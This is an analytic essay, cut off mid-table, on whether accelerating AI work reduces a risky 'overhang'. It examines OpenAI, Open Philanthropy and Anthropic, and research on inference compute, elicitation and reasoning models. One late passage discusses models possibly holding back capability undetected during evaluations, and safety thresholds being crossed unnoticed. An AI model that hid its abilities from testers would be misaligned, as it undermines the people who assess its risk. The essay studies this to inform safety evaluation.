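In the published comments, Nate Soares of MIRI chose "no idea". He feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and he didn't think anybody had a workable plan for what to do when dangerous capabilities appeared. Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on what the money paid for. He thought a $5 million project to train leading models in many game environments would be bad, but that smaller training runs costing less than $1 million were probably good.

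A commenter objected to how Cotra had run the survey. She had chosen the respondents herself, had a lot of influence over funding in their field, and had opened her message by saying she wanted to launch the project. The survey wasn't anonymous either. The commenter thought an independent party should have designed and run it. Cotra was also married to Christiano, which she disclosed, so ARC Evals couldn't apply for the money.

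These are fair criticisms, but the low response rate isn't enough to reverse the result. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. Surveying a different 47 people might have changed the result more.

On 10 November 2023, Cotra (2023) announced two requests for proposals, one for tests of language-model agents and one for studying and forecasting the effects of language models. Slides about the programme ruled out projects to build more capable agents and suggested that researchers could reduce some risks by keeping their tests private.

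The distinction between measuring and building was hard to maintain. Max Nadeau, presenting the programme at a launch webinar, said researchers would often have to put some effort into building a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that most of the work should go into measurement. A critic later complained that the grants were paying for agent development, and quoted a group whose flagship project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software on its own.

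The survey is therefore good evidence that Cotra took the risk of acting alone seriously. But her message didn't use the overhang argument, so the survey is poor evidence that safety researchers accepted it. She counted acceleration as a downside and asked whether other benefits outweighed it.

### OpenAI and the compute overhang

OpenAI did use the argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, the same month as Conjecture's essay, Sam Altman wrote that "many of us" favored short timelines and a slow takeoff. His reasons were that shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier and were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

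OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* is mostly about releasing systems gradually so that people and governments have time to adjust, but it also includes some commitments to restraint. It says it might at some point be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how quickly they increase the compute used to create new models. It also says OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. It doesn't say what evidence would show that this point had arrived.

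In a sceptical response on Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil had promised to do everything environmentalists wanted, as carefully as possible, once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased by this promise but would learn little from it about how much oil the company would produce before then.

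OpenAI's actions on chips are harder to reconcile with the argument. Altman later tried to persuade the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in new chip production. By Christiano's reasoning, expanding the hardware supply is the kind of acceleration with the worst clawback, so someone mainly concerned about a compute overhang should have been especially reluctant to do it.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion of Altman's chip plans considered falling hardware costs more or less inevitable. If that were completely true, a new factory would do little harm. But investors pay for factories because they expect to get more chips or get them sooner.

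Another LessWrong commenter said the argument would seem more sincere if OpenAI had tried to quickly scale up anything other than capabilities. The commenter wanted to see, for example, an alignment project with staffing close to that of a major training run. Someone replied that a careful developer that steps aside slows progress only slightly and leaves the overhang for someone else. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the careful developer couldn't put more of its staff on alignment.

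By 2026, OpenAI was also using a lot of inference-time compute on its own research. Before June, its agents did less work than its human researchers, measured by time. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A researcher at the 90th percentile for spending used more than $7,000 of tokens a day. Fortune (2026) adds that experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help at least once.

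Much of the extra computation went into making better AI, whereas the hope was that more inference would give the public an early look at expensive systems. Jakub Pachocki's warning against scaling at maximum speed, published alongside these figures, shows that the company's leaders could still argue for restraint. But it came more than three years after OpenAI had given overhang as a reason for short timelines.

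Christiano, who had done most to develop the idea of clawback and had worked at OpenAI, didn't think the argument justified the company's conduct. In February 2023 he wrote that OpenAI offered altruistic reasons for accelerating AI but was "probably net bad for existential safety", though he didn't think the case was obvious.

### Anthropic's founders

In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported the research programme AI Safety Camp, published a long criticism of the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He warned readers that it wasn't balanced. He wanted to set out the case against them because Anthropic's staff already made their own case.

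One justification for building large models early was that it would reduce a hardware overhang. Christiano remembered this as a fairly common argument at OpenAI in its early days. In hindsight, he thought the effect was real, and he guessed that it mattered more than all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier.

Ellen had three objections to the overhang argument. First, using more chips increases demand for them, so Microsoft builds more data centres and Nvidia makes more chips. Second, somebody who was only racing could use the same argument, and Ellen thought Altman's chip plans showed this. Third, the argument assumes that AGI is inevitable or desirable, although governments have banned new technologies before.

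A commenter replied that it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come early than late, because if companies had scaled up language models later, better chips would have made everything happen much faster. Ellen asked how this accounted for the investment in chips that the models had caused, and admitted that he didn't know how to model it. The commenter accepted that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still thought that earlier language models meant a slower takeoff.

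The commenter and Ellen could both be right. Suppose the world has enough chips for developers to use 100 times as much computation as they do now. If they increase their use tenfold, and the extra demand triples the supply, the possible jump falls from 100-fold to 30-fold. But the maximum available computation is now three times higher, and developers have moved closer to it. The commenter cares most about the size of the jump, while Ellen cares about how soon AI becomes dangerous and how far it can go.

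Ellen's objection about chips applies less directly to search. A better prompt or search procedure works on existing chips, though it may still lead companies to order more.

He also found it notable that Christiano, who had defended reducing the overhang, later tentatively supported a pause that covered hardware. But the two positions are consistent, because if spare hardware is dangerous, a pause that lets chips pile up is worse than one that doesn't.

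### Why motive does not settle the question

A person can have a selfish reason for believing something true. If an oil company argued that nuclear power was safer than coal, its interest in selling oil wouldn't change the accident statistics. Learning about someone's motive should change how much weight people give to their opinion, but it doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

Suppose you think the overhang argument is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that a careful outsider would endorse it 80% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. The outsider's endorsement should raise your confidence from 50% to 80%. Somebody paid to develop AI might endorse it 95% of the time if it were right and 80% of the time if it were wrong, so their endorsement should raise your confidence only to about 54%. That is very weak evidence for the argument, but it isn't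 a reason to think the argument is false.

People's motives can most easily bias the argument where it depends on guesses. The arithmetic (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0) is easy to check, but nobody can yet check the assumption that half of each lost day comes back. A person who wants to go ahead can therefore choose a convenient number without making any visible mistake. Critics can do the same, and Shah's account suggests that some parts of the safety community would approve of their doing so.

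### Tests of a sincere use

It is therefore more useful to ask what somebody who really believed the argument would do differently from somebody who wanted an excuse:

- **Give an estimate of clawback.** A number can turn out to be wrong, and it can also be too small to justify the plan.
- **Compare the plan with what others would do anyway.** If other people would soon make the same advance, an honest account marks down the benefit as well as the harm.
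- **Say when to stop.** Clawback depends on there being time left in which progress can slow down. Somebody who takes this seriously should be able to describe the evidence that would make further acceleration too dangerous.
- **Accept the argument when it favours restraint.** The same reasoning that supports early work on agents counts against expanding the supply of chips.

| | Clawback estimate | What others would do | When to stop | Restraint |
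|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals and Christiano | Half of each day returned | Others would soon find the same improvements | Slow down past GPT-4 if existing models could already be transformative | Discouraged deliberate acceleration of agents |
| Open Philanthropy | None in Cotra's message, which didn't rely on clawback | Not discussed in the message | Cotra asked whether most experts would want to stop the project | Ruled out projects to build more capable agents |
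| OpenAI in 2023 | None | Not discussed | A promise to change plans, with no threshold | Altman later sought more chip production |
| Early OpenAI staff, as Ellen describes them | A rough comparison, made in hindsight | Ellen says they assumed AGI was inevitable | None described | Christiano later supported a pause that included hardware |

Christiano answers this objection best, mainly because he applied the argument against his own side. His central estimate for agents was zero, which would be unlikely if he were looking for an excuse to accelerate. The weakest part of his argument is his stopping condition, which covers only one extreme case, and he doesn't explain how anyone would recognise that case in time.

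Open Philanthropy also does well, but it was defending measurement rather than acceleration, so its result doesn't justify a company's plan to build better agents. OpenAI does worst, especially on restraint. Altman may have omitted an estimate only because he was writing for a general audience. OpenAI's effort to increase chip production is harder to explain if the overhang was an important reason for its strategy, though it would make sense if the company simply wanted more chips.

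These tests can't show that anyone is right. A sincere person may badly misestimate clawback, and a cynical company may happen to release a system at a good time. The tests also matter less for companies that would have built reasoning models anyway because customers pay for them. The argument has more influence over people who would otherwise hesitate, such as a safety researcher deciding whether to publish a better agent or a regulator deciding whether to slow one down.

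## How much unused capability existing models hold

Advancing search early makes sense only if existing models can do much more than people now get out of them. Otherwise, there is no later jump in capability to prevent, and the work only brings stronger AI closer. Researchers have been measuring parts of this unused capability since 2021, mostly in board games, mathematics and programming.

### Turning a gain into training compute

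The basic test for unused capability is to freeze a model's weights, so that it learns nothing new, then give it more inference-time compute or better scaffolding and record how much its score rises.

The rise is hard to interpret by itself, because ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten on a history test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

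**Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C**

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C′* is the computation needed to train a model that reaches the improved score without help. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40% when it answers immediately and 55% when it reasons first. If a model would need 5 × 10^24 training operations to score 55% when answering immediately, the gain is 5.

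A gain can also be expressed as months of progress. GPT-4 used very roughly 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and came out almost three years later, so at that pace a gain of 10 corresponded to a little under a year and a half. The true figure is lower, because developers also found better ways to train models during those years.

The gain measured in either unit depends heavily on the test. Giving a model a calculator may improve its arithmetic as much as a large increase in training compute would, but do nothing for its essays, whereas more training tends to improve a model at nearly everything. In an extreme case from Davidson and colleagues, training a model to follow instructions improved its performance on an instruction-following test as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold would, but gave no benefit on many other language tests.

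### Board games and early language models

The cleanest measurement comes from the board game Hex. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Another program already played Hex perfectly on boards of these sizes, which gave Jones a fixed standard for comparison. Jones saved copies of the networks at many points in training and had some of these copies play with different amounts of search, from 1 to 512 positions per move.

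On the largest board, 15 times as much search improved a network's play about as much as ten times as much training, so either could replace the other. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to need far less compute than training for the same gain. Jones's eventual explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet.

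If this rate had held from 1 position to 512, search would have been worth about 200 times the training compute. But each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve, so extra search eventually stopped helping. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the experiment in *Trading off compute in training and inference* and found that search could replace at most about 40 times the training compute at a reasonable rate of exchange. As play approached perfection, the two could no longer be traded for each other.

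They also estimated the rates for language models of GPT-4's generation:

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or very specific skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in sequence or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking a solution is cheap and failed attempts cost little | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

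Villalobos and Atkinson had observed the last of these only in programming and formal mathematics. They doubted that anyone could reach such figures elsewhere by combining techniques, because techniques that help in the same way tend to interfere with each other. They expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

Companies save money by using little inference for each customer. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected that anyone willing to pay more per question, including the company's own researchers, could get a substantially more capable version of the same model. They thought GPT-4 with enough inference should match, on some tasks, a model larger than any that existed.

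Davidson and colleagues looked at a wider range of improvements, using results from other people's papers. Most were worth more than 5 times the training compute and many more than 20. Some of them involved retraining the model. The following left its weights alone:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
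| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent, LATS, that searches among possible programs | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Having a second model rate 100 answers and pick the best | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

The "more than" figures are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues often couldn't work out the exact gain and knew only that the improved model had beaten some larger model without the improvement. They had little confidence in any single number but thought the numbers were informative as a group.

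Some of these gains shrink outside the test that produced them. When METR (2024) compared agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it had trouble finding strong published agents to include. LATS, for instance, assumes that an agent can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks, like most real tasks, didn't allow. Small software details also mattered a lot. One well-known agent design performed very poorly until METR changed how the agent ran commands to handle very long outputs and programs that never finished.

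### A small model against one 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared extra inference with extra training. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems for high-school students. The model could use additional computation either to revise its answer several times or to search among possible solutions, guided by a second model that estimated whether each step was correct. The researchers then compared its performance with that of a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away.

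To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total computation, counting training and use together. A model with *M* times as many parameters costs *M* times as much to train on the same text, and *M* times as much for every token it writes. If both models read *X* tokens in training, and the larger one will write *Y* tokens over its working life, the usual estimates (6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token written) give the number of times more tokens that the smaller model can afford to write:

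**Extra inference = M + 3 × (M − 1) × X ÷ Y**

Suppose a large model has 14 times as many parameters as a small one, and both are trained on the same number of tokens. If the large model generates as many tokens in use as it was trained on, the small model can generate 53 times as many for the same total compute. That multiple rises to 404 if people use the models a tenth as much, and falls to about 18 if they use them ten times as much. Letting a small model think for a long time is therefore a good use of compute for someone with a few important questions, but a poor one for a company with millions of customers.

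Snell and colleagues found that question difficulty mattered just as much. They measured how hard each question was for the small model by having the model answer it 2,048 times. With extra inference, the small model often beat a larger one on easy and intermediate questions, and sometimes on hard questions when usage was low. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little under any conditions, and a larger model was the better choice.

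In Snell and colleagues' experiments, extra inference compute mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, and did little for problems far beyond its reach. This makes the unused capability less alarming, but greater reliability can still be dangerous. An agent that completes each of 20 steps 90% of the time finishes the whole job in 12% of attempts, while one that completes each step 99% of the time finishes in 82%.

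They also found that choosing the method according to the difficulty of the question worked as well as picking the best of many answers, with about a quarter of the computation, not counting the 2,048 attempts. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, which tested eight open models and generated more than 30 billion tokens. No method was best everywhere, and the right choice depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the budget. Anyone who uses one method for everything is therefore probably leaving some capability unused, even with plenty of compute.

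In the PaLM 2 experiment, Snell and colleagues first had to train the model to revise its answers and judge its own steps, because in 2024 even strong models did both badly. The experiment therefore wasn't strictly a test of frozen weights, and that small amount of training mattered more than any prompt.

### What reasoning models changed

With o1, OpenAI did this kind of training on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published about a year later, compared o1 with GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model it was probably based on. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the improvement was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Across several mathematics and science tests and several pairs of models, Epoch's central estimate was about 10 times, and individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100. The reasoning training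 probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

So GPT-4o had a lot of capability, at least on these tests, that prompting alone had not brought out. Whether this counts as an overhang in *existing* models depends on how much further training the definition allows. It probably should count for someone worried about surprises, since a developer can do such training quickly and at modest cost.

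Epoch also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of thinking for longer, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the same weights can run with or without extended thinking. Each factor accounted for about half of the gain. Because these gains multiply, half of a tenfold gain is √10, or about 3.2. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so with the weights fixed, 10 to 20 times as much inference gave about the same gain as roughly three times as much training. Epoch warned that all these figures were very uncertain, because it had few data points and had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially its predecessor with reasoning training added.

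More recent data give a somewhat better rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, collected scores for many models and grouped them by training compute and tokens used. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that matching a model with 10 times the training compute takes about 25 times as much inference, though the token counts in the main example (1.6 million and 111,300) differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated three years earlier. At the 25-fold rate, matching a model with 100 times the training compute would take about 600 times as much inference.

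These comparisons are between different models, and newer ones may be better for reasons unrelated to compute. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because the company released them on the same day and each has three levels of reasoning effort. The larger model took about 9 times as much computation to train and scored higher at every level. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on a test of agents using tools. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra inference on hard tasks, while smaller ones have more to gain on easy tasks. If so, each new generation of better base models adds to the stock of unused capability.

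In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after some number of tokens, and using the most tokens often didn't produce the highest score. That number has tended to grow over time, but the gain from each extra token has shown no consistent trend. Developers have mostly extended the range over which thinking longer helps.

### Why checkable tasks give the largest gains

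Nearly all of these numbers come from tasks where a program can check the answer. This matters because repeated attempts help only if a successful one can be identified.

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share *p* of its attempts. A checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random from the answers it accepts. However many attempts the model makes, the probability that the chosen answer is right can't rise above:

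**p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)**

| Model's success rate per attempt | Checker accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 1% of them | Accepts 5% of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |

With a perfect checker, enough attempts will solve even a problem that the model gets right once in a thousand tries. If the checker is wrong 1% of the time, the same problem is almost out of reach, because the checker accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that repeated attempts could substitute for about 1,000 times more training compute when checking took few resources, but only about 10 times more when it took many.

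Choosing the answer that a checker rates highest, the more usual method, can be worse than choosing at random. The more answers a model writes, the more likely it is that the checker will give a wrong one a high rating. Snell and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a checker on public data from another model. Picking the answer it rated highest out of many was enough to exploit its mistakes, so they had to train a different checker.

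Training has the same difficulty, because developers can't easily reward good work that a program can't check. Epoch found that reasoning models barely improved on a creative writing test or on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found minimal improvement in personal writing from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

The gains extend beyond mathematics and programming. Only about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. On a test of open-ended creative answers, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also beat GPT-4.5, which had probably received more training compute. But benchmarks tend to use questions with definite answers, so the collection overrepresents the tasks that suit reasoning models best. Failure also has consequences in some real tasks, so an agent negotiating a contract, for example, can't make 100 attempts and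 keep the best one.

Some of the most dangerous abilities are easy to check, which adds to the worry about a sudden jump. For example, it is usually clear whether an attack on a computer system got in. In December 2025, Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described the world as being in a "cyber-AI capability overhang", with capabilities still emerging as people got better at eliciting them. Persuading a government or running a company gives slower and less certain feedback, so extra attempts should help less there.

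### The 2025 dispute over what remains

The sharpest recent disagreement about how much unused capability models hold began with *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (Alfour, 2025), a post by Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at Conjecture. Alfour argued that people consistently underestimate what existing models can do. Most of the abilities people now associate with GPT-3 were unknown when OpenAI released it, and users discovered them as they learned to prompt it and built software around it. Companies have since moved on to each new generation before finding out what the last one could do.

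One commenter's best guess was that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning had brought out much of the easily reached capability, at least on the kinds of task developers used for training. Vast spending on inference, comparable to human wages or well above them, might still advance a model's abilities by 6 to 12 months, but the commenter thought this somewhat impractical because the results would be so expensive.

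Falling prices offer a rough check on that estimate. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has been falling by a median factor of about 73 a year. If users could get future performance now by spending more at today's prices, getting 6 months ahead would cost about 9 times the normal amount and 12 months about 73 times. Excluding the scores distorted by o1's very high price and weighting the rest by precision lowers the annual factor to 27, so 12 months would cost 27 times the normal amount. The commenter's figure is therefore plausible for budgets well below "vast". It would be too low for very large budgets if performance kept improving with spending, but so far performance has plateaued before spending reached that level.

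The commenter also thought there was little room to spend more, since GPT-5 at its highest setting was already fairly expensive and probably not a terrible use of inference. Someone objected that this didn't follow, which seems right, since a reasonable way to spend money may be far from the best one. The amount of inference available also keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so a budget that was extravagant in 2025 may soon be ordinary.

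Other readers asked Alfour for an example of something useful that current models could do but nobody had got them to do. He named methods (better prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolding) rather than tasks. One of them said that, in their experience, models failed because they weren't intelligent enough, for instance when answering questions about a large, unfamiliar program with complicated logic. Alfour replied that people would know far more about using these models in three years, just as they knew far more now than three years earlier, and that failing to think of an example now proved little.

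That is a fair point about the limits of anyone's imagination, but it makes the claim hard to test. Another reader proposed a better test, which is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with the best possible elicitation, match today's models. By this test, GPT-4o had a large overhang if a round of reinforcement learning counts as elicitation, and probably a much smaller one if only prompts and scaffolding do.

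The discussion's evidence on scaffolding supports the same conclusion. On a popular test of fixing real software, Claude 4 Opus scored 67% with only a command-line tool and 74% in a better set-up. METR worked hard to improve agents on its own tests and outperformed many commercial ones, but one commenter said it gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. The same commenter thought reasoning models had revealed an overhang in post-training but didn't know how much remained.

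Scaffolding may help more on tasks that have received less attention. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop, the model made a series of bad business decisions, and the company thought many of them very likely came from inadequate scaffolding. A commenter had seen similar mistakes in other such experiments, but far fewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had received much more work. Another replied that models are worse at operating ordinary computer software than at programming anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation.

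The commenter who gave the 6-to-12-month estimate suggested a rough upper limit on how well a model could do messy tasks that are hard to check. Developers train hardest on programming and mathematics, so testers could assume that with better elicitation a model would do as well on messy tasks as it already does on those. If a model can finish a programming job that takes a person four hours, testers would treat it as able to finish an office management job of the same length, even if it currently can't. This sensible precaution probably errs on the safe side for most work, but it works less well for abilities that have no obvious equivalent in programming or in which models might do better than people.

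A further reply argued that the gap might widen as models improve. Current elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system, and they might fail gradually, with no clear sign that a model was holding back. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes some ways this could happen. A common method is to train a model on examples of people doing a task well, but the model might do better with an inhuman strategy that none of the examples show. It might also need more examples than anyone has. How well elicitation works is, in Redwood's words, "a messy empirical question".

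Alfour worried most about safety rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability. If models can do more than tests reveal, a company may discover that its model has reached that level only after the model is well past it. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had suggested a safety buffer, with precautions starting below the level considered dangerous. A buffer of 6 to 12 months of progress would cover the commenter's estimate for heavy spending on inference, but it would not have been enough for GPT-4o on mathematics and science if a tenfold gain was really worth more than a year.

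## Whether the arrival of reasoning models slowed later progress

OpenAI's o1 is the closest thing there is to a real test of clawback, the part of an early gain that is later offset by slower progress. GPT-4o had a lot of capability that prompting alone didn't elicit, and in September 2024 OpenAI showed that more reinforcement learning could elicit much of it. If clawback is large, o1 used up easy gains, and later progress should have been slower than it would otherwise have been. If early gains mainly attract money and speed up research, later progress should have been faster. o1 may also have moved everything forward by some months and changed nothing else.

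### Whether a delayed field catches up

AI Impacts compared two simple models of what happens when a leading developer stops making its training runs bigger and later starts again. In the catch-up model, the developer soon returns to an underlying curve of progress. In the other model, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause delays later progress by a year. AI Impacts thought the truth was somewhere in between but didn't know where.

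Both models also apply to a method found early. Clawback is complete if a field that found the method late would soon have caught up, because finding it early then makes no lasting difference. If the late field would have stayed a year behind, finding the method a year early gains the full year, and there is no clawback.

One way to choose between the models is to ask how good a system of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, progress came from computation, and anyone with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the years of practice in between mattered too. AI Impacts expected practice to matter somewhat, because a developer will do a training run of 10^28 operations better if it did one of 10^27 the year before.

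AI Impacts also listed several ways AI progress leads to more progress. Better AI helps with research, earns revenue, attracts investors and talented staff, and can produce useful data. But frightening abilities may lead the public or governments to hold AI back. AI Impacts thought the effects that speed up progress were stronger, which makes a complete catch-up less realistic.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, makes a similar argument based on bottlenecks. Progress in AI needs hardware, algorithms, supporting infrastructure (such as tools for very large training runs) and enough skilled people working together. A pause would reduce demand for all of these, so chip makers would invest less, fewer people would enter the field, and less money would go into research and infrastructure. Much of this work also has to happen in sequence. The post therefore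 argues that using up an overhang after a pause would take nearly as long as making the same progress without the pause.

According to the post, an overhang also leaves safety researchers with less time only if developers use it up much faster than takeoff would otherwise have gone. If even a gradual takeoff would last only a couple of years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, for this to happen.

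A commenter disagreed, using a three-year pause as an example. Three new generations of chips, each four times better, would provide 64 times as much computation for the same money. Better algorithms would multiply that by at least another 64, and budgets that doubled every year would multiply it by 8. The first training run after the pause could then use about 32,000 times as much effective computation. The post's author replied that Nvidia plans its chips around expected demand, and questioned whether AI companies would keep raising their budgets during a pause. The commenter answered that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for games, and that people would keep buying chips to run existing models.

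Another commenter thought that whether the post was right depended on what the pause covered. It would be right if all AI research stopped. But if the pause stopped only the largest training runs, nearly everything else would continue, and about 90% of the overhang problem would remain.

If nobody had thought of o1's training method, the situation would be more like the narrow pause, because one kind of algorithm would be missing while chip factories, data centres and pre-training carried on. The post's author accepted that a sharp rise is much less surprising when only one input has been held back. The bottleneck argument is therefore weaker against clawback for search than against warnings about pausing AI, unless o1 was one reason companies bought more chips and hired more people.

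The record also suggests how fast developers use up a stock of this kind. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, DeepSeek and Google had reasoning models out by late January 2025, and Anthropic followed on 24 February. Four developers had therefore released reasoning models within five and a half months, much faster than the pace predicted in the post for an overhang. But reasoning models were still improving quickly two years later, so developers have taken years to use up the stock, if they have used it up at all.

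### An informal check on other technologies

In February 2023, in the discussion of Conjecture's essay, a researcher at AI Impacts described unpublished work relevant to this question. The group had collected data on advances in AI and other technologies and compared two hypotheses.

Under one hypothesis, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, and each new system falls above or below it by chance. After a system far above the trend, progress will seem slow until the trend catches up. Under the other hypothesis, advances of random size happen at random times and add up, so a large advance brings every later milestone closer.

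The data seemed to fit the second hypothesis better, which would mean no clawback. A large advance had no apparent effect on the later percentage rate of progress. If a technology improved by 20% a year before a breakthrough, it went on improving by about 20% a year afterwards, from a higher level.

The researcher called the work "super preliminary" and cautioned that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and that nobody had done remotely rigorous statistics. The researcher also noted that most of the trends were exponential, so the result might not hold for a technology about to level off.

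The group also left out the hypothesis that the researcher found most plausible, in which advances come from a limited supply and each one leaves fewer to find. This is very close to Christiano's "dry tinder". The group skipped it because the technologies being modelled weren't slowing down. The researcher's best guess was still that faster progress now means slower progress later, though the results were a reason for caution. So the finding is evidence against clawback as a general law of technology, but it has little bearing on a neglected area with a few easy improvements available.

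### What the capability scores show

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

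To see whether progress slowed *after* the jump, it helps to split the reasoning period in two. These rates come from Epoch's scores for the record-holding model at each date:

| Period | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 14.9 |

Progress was almost exactly as fast in the second period as in the first, but this result depends on the starting point. The best score rose by 6 points in the three months from o1-mini to the full version of o1, in December 2024. It then rose at only 9.5 points a year until GPT-5 Pro, ten months later, and at 18 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. In October 2025, someone could have cited the jump and the slower stretch after it as evidence of clawback, though progress in that stretch was still faster than the old rate of 6 points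 a year. By June 2026, the slowdown had disappeared.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more formally for a change of pace. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only the data up to a given date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then repeated the test with later dates. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to the models without reasoning training and another to the reasoning models. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

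The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work, but it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

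### Whether the change began before o1

It is less clear that reasoning models caused the faster pace. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with a best-fit date for the change of 8 April 2024, five months before o1's release. The 90% range for that date ended on 19 August 2024, also before the release.

Epoch's method may have put the date too early, because it required the two lines to meet where the trend changed, which rules out a sudden jump. If a jump did happen in September, the method could fit it only by starting the steeper line sooner. Epoch's later trend lines for reasoning models and for other models cross in early February 2024 if the steeper line is extended backwards. A jump in September would therefore produce an estimate of roughly April.

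However, models without reasoning training also began improving faster. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the best of them gained about 3 points a year. From then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, they gained about 11 a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, so the earlier rate is rough. Some of the later models may also have learned from text that reasoning models wrote. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 4 points ahead of GPT-4 before o1 appeared. The September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored higher still, came out only 12 days after o1-preview, probably too soon to have learned much from it.

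According to Epoch AI, developers began using more inference-time compute, doing more reinforcement learning, and training models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds that a real acceleration may be gradual, with no single start date. Comparing the years before and after o1 therefore attributes to o1 some progress that would have happened without it.

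### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons tend to grow exponentially, so a slowdown would appear as a longer doubling time. The following comes from METR's older results, as Epoch AI lists them:

| Period | Change in time horizon | Doubling time |
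|---|---|---:|
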